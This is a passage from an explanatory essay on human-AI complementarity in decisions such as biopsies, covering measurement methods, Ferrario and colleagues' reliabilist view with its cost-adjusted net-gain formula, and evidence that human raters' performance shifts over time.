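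Other researchers compare decision-makers who are assigned cases almost at random but act at different rates. If one doctor orders biopsies for 20% of similar patients and another for 40%, the second doctor's biopsies show outcomes for some patients the first would not have tested. This method requires no new tests, but it provides no biopsy results for patients whom no doctor would biopsy, and the doctors may differ in skill as well as caution.

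Delayed outcomes can fill more of the gaps. A cancer missed today may appear in a registry two years later, and several years without a diagnosis suggest that a patient was healthy. Researchers can also study the registry without showing it to the doctors, so the measurement doesn't affect what the doctors learn. But some cancers will have started after the decision, some patients will have moved away, and the hospital may have replaced the algorithm by the time the outcomes are known.

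### Knowing only afterwards

All these methods describe past decisions. Ferrario and colleagues see this as a limit of complementarity itself, since someone who had the true answer when deciding would not need the machine. They propose treating past complementarity as evidence about the process that produced it. A patient then has some reason to accept the team's diagnosis if the same kind of teamwork has been reliable on similar cases.

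This idea comes from computational reliabilism, the theory that accepting a computer's output is justified if the process behind it usually gives adequate results. Ferrario and colleagues extend the theory by treating the doctor and the algorithm as a single process. They count performance as evidence of reliability, along with scientific standards and institutional practice, such as outside validation, training, and monitoring after updates. Complementarity is not sufficient for reliability. It is also not necessary, because a doctor who always follows a perfect algorithm is reliable even though no team can outperform that algorithm.

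They also propose a checklist for reporting how the person and the machine work together, and a measure that counts the cost:

net gain = min(L_H, L_M) − L_T − λ × cost.

The conversion rate λ is the improvement an institution demands for each extra unit of resources it uses. If biopsy decisions showed the same 0.067 gain as the inspectors with notes, at a prevalence and threshold of 0.1, the benefit would be equivalent to avoiding 60 needless biopsies per 1,000 patients. If this took 100 extra hours of doctors' time for those patients, the hospital would have to decide whether avoiding one needless biopsy was worth an hour and forty minutes. Ferrario and colleagues advise regulators not to require complementarity, since institutions might then use a lot of resources for a tiny gain.

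The proposal makes sensible use of past results, but a good record is useful only while the conditions behind it last. A gain from private information may disappear when the algorithm receives the same data, and a gain from different errors may not survive an update. A hospital that knew which explanation accounted for its gain would know which changes called for a new test.

People's performance can also change over time. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who checked facts without help were right 75.1% of the time in the first wave of experiments and 82.7% in a later wave, when they had more practice. Combining separate human and AI judgments by confidence was still more accurate than either alone, at 90.3%. But showing raters the evidence the AI had found, previously the most effective form of assistance, no longer produced a significant improvement. Also showing them the AI's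 judgments and confidence made them less accurate than they were without help. An organisation that tested the assistance only in the first wave would have kept using it.
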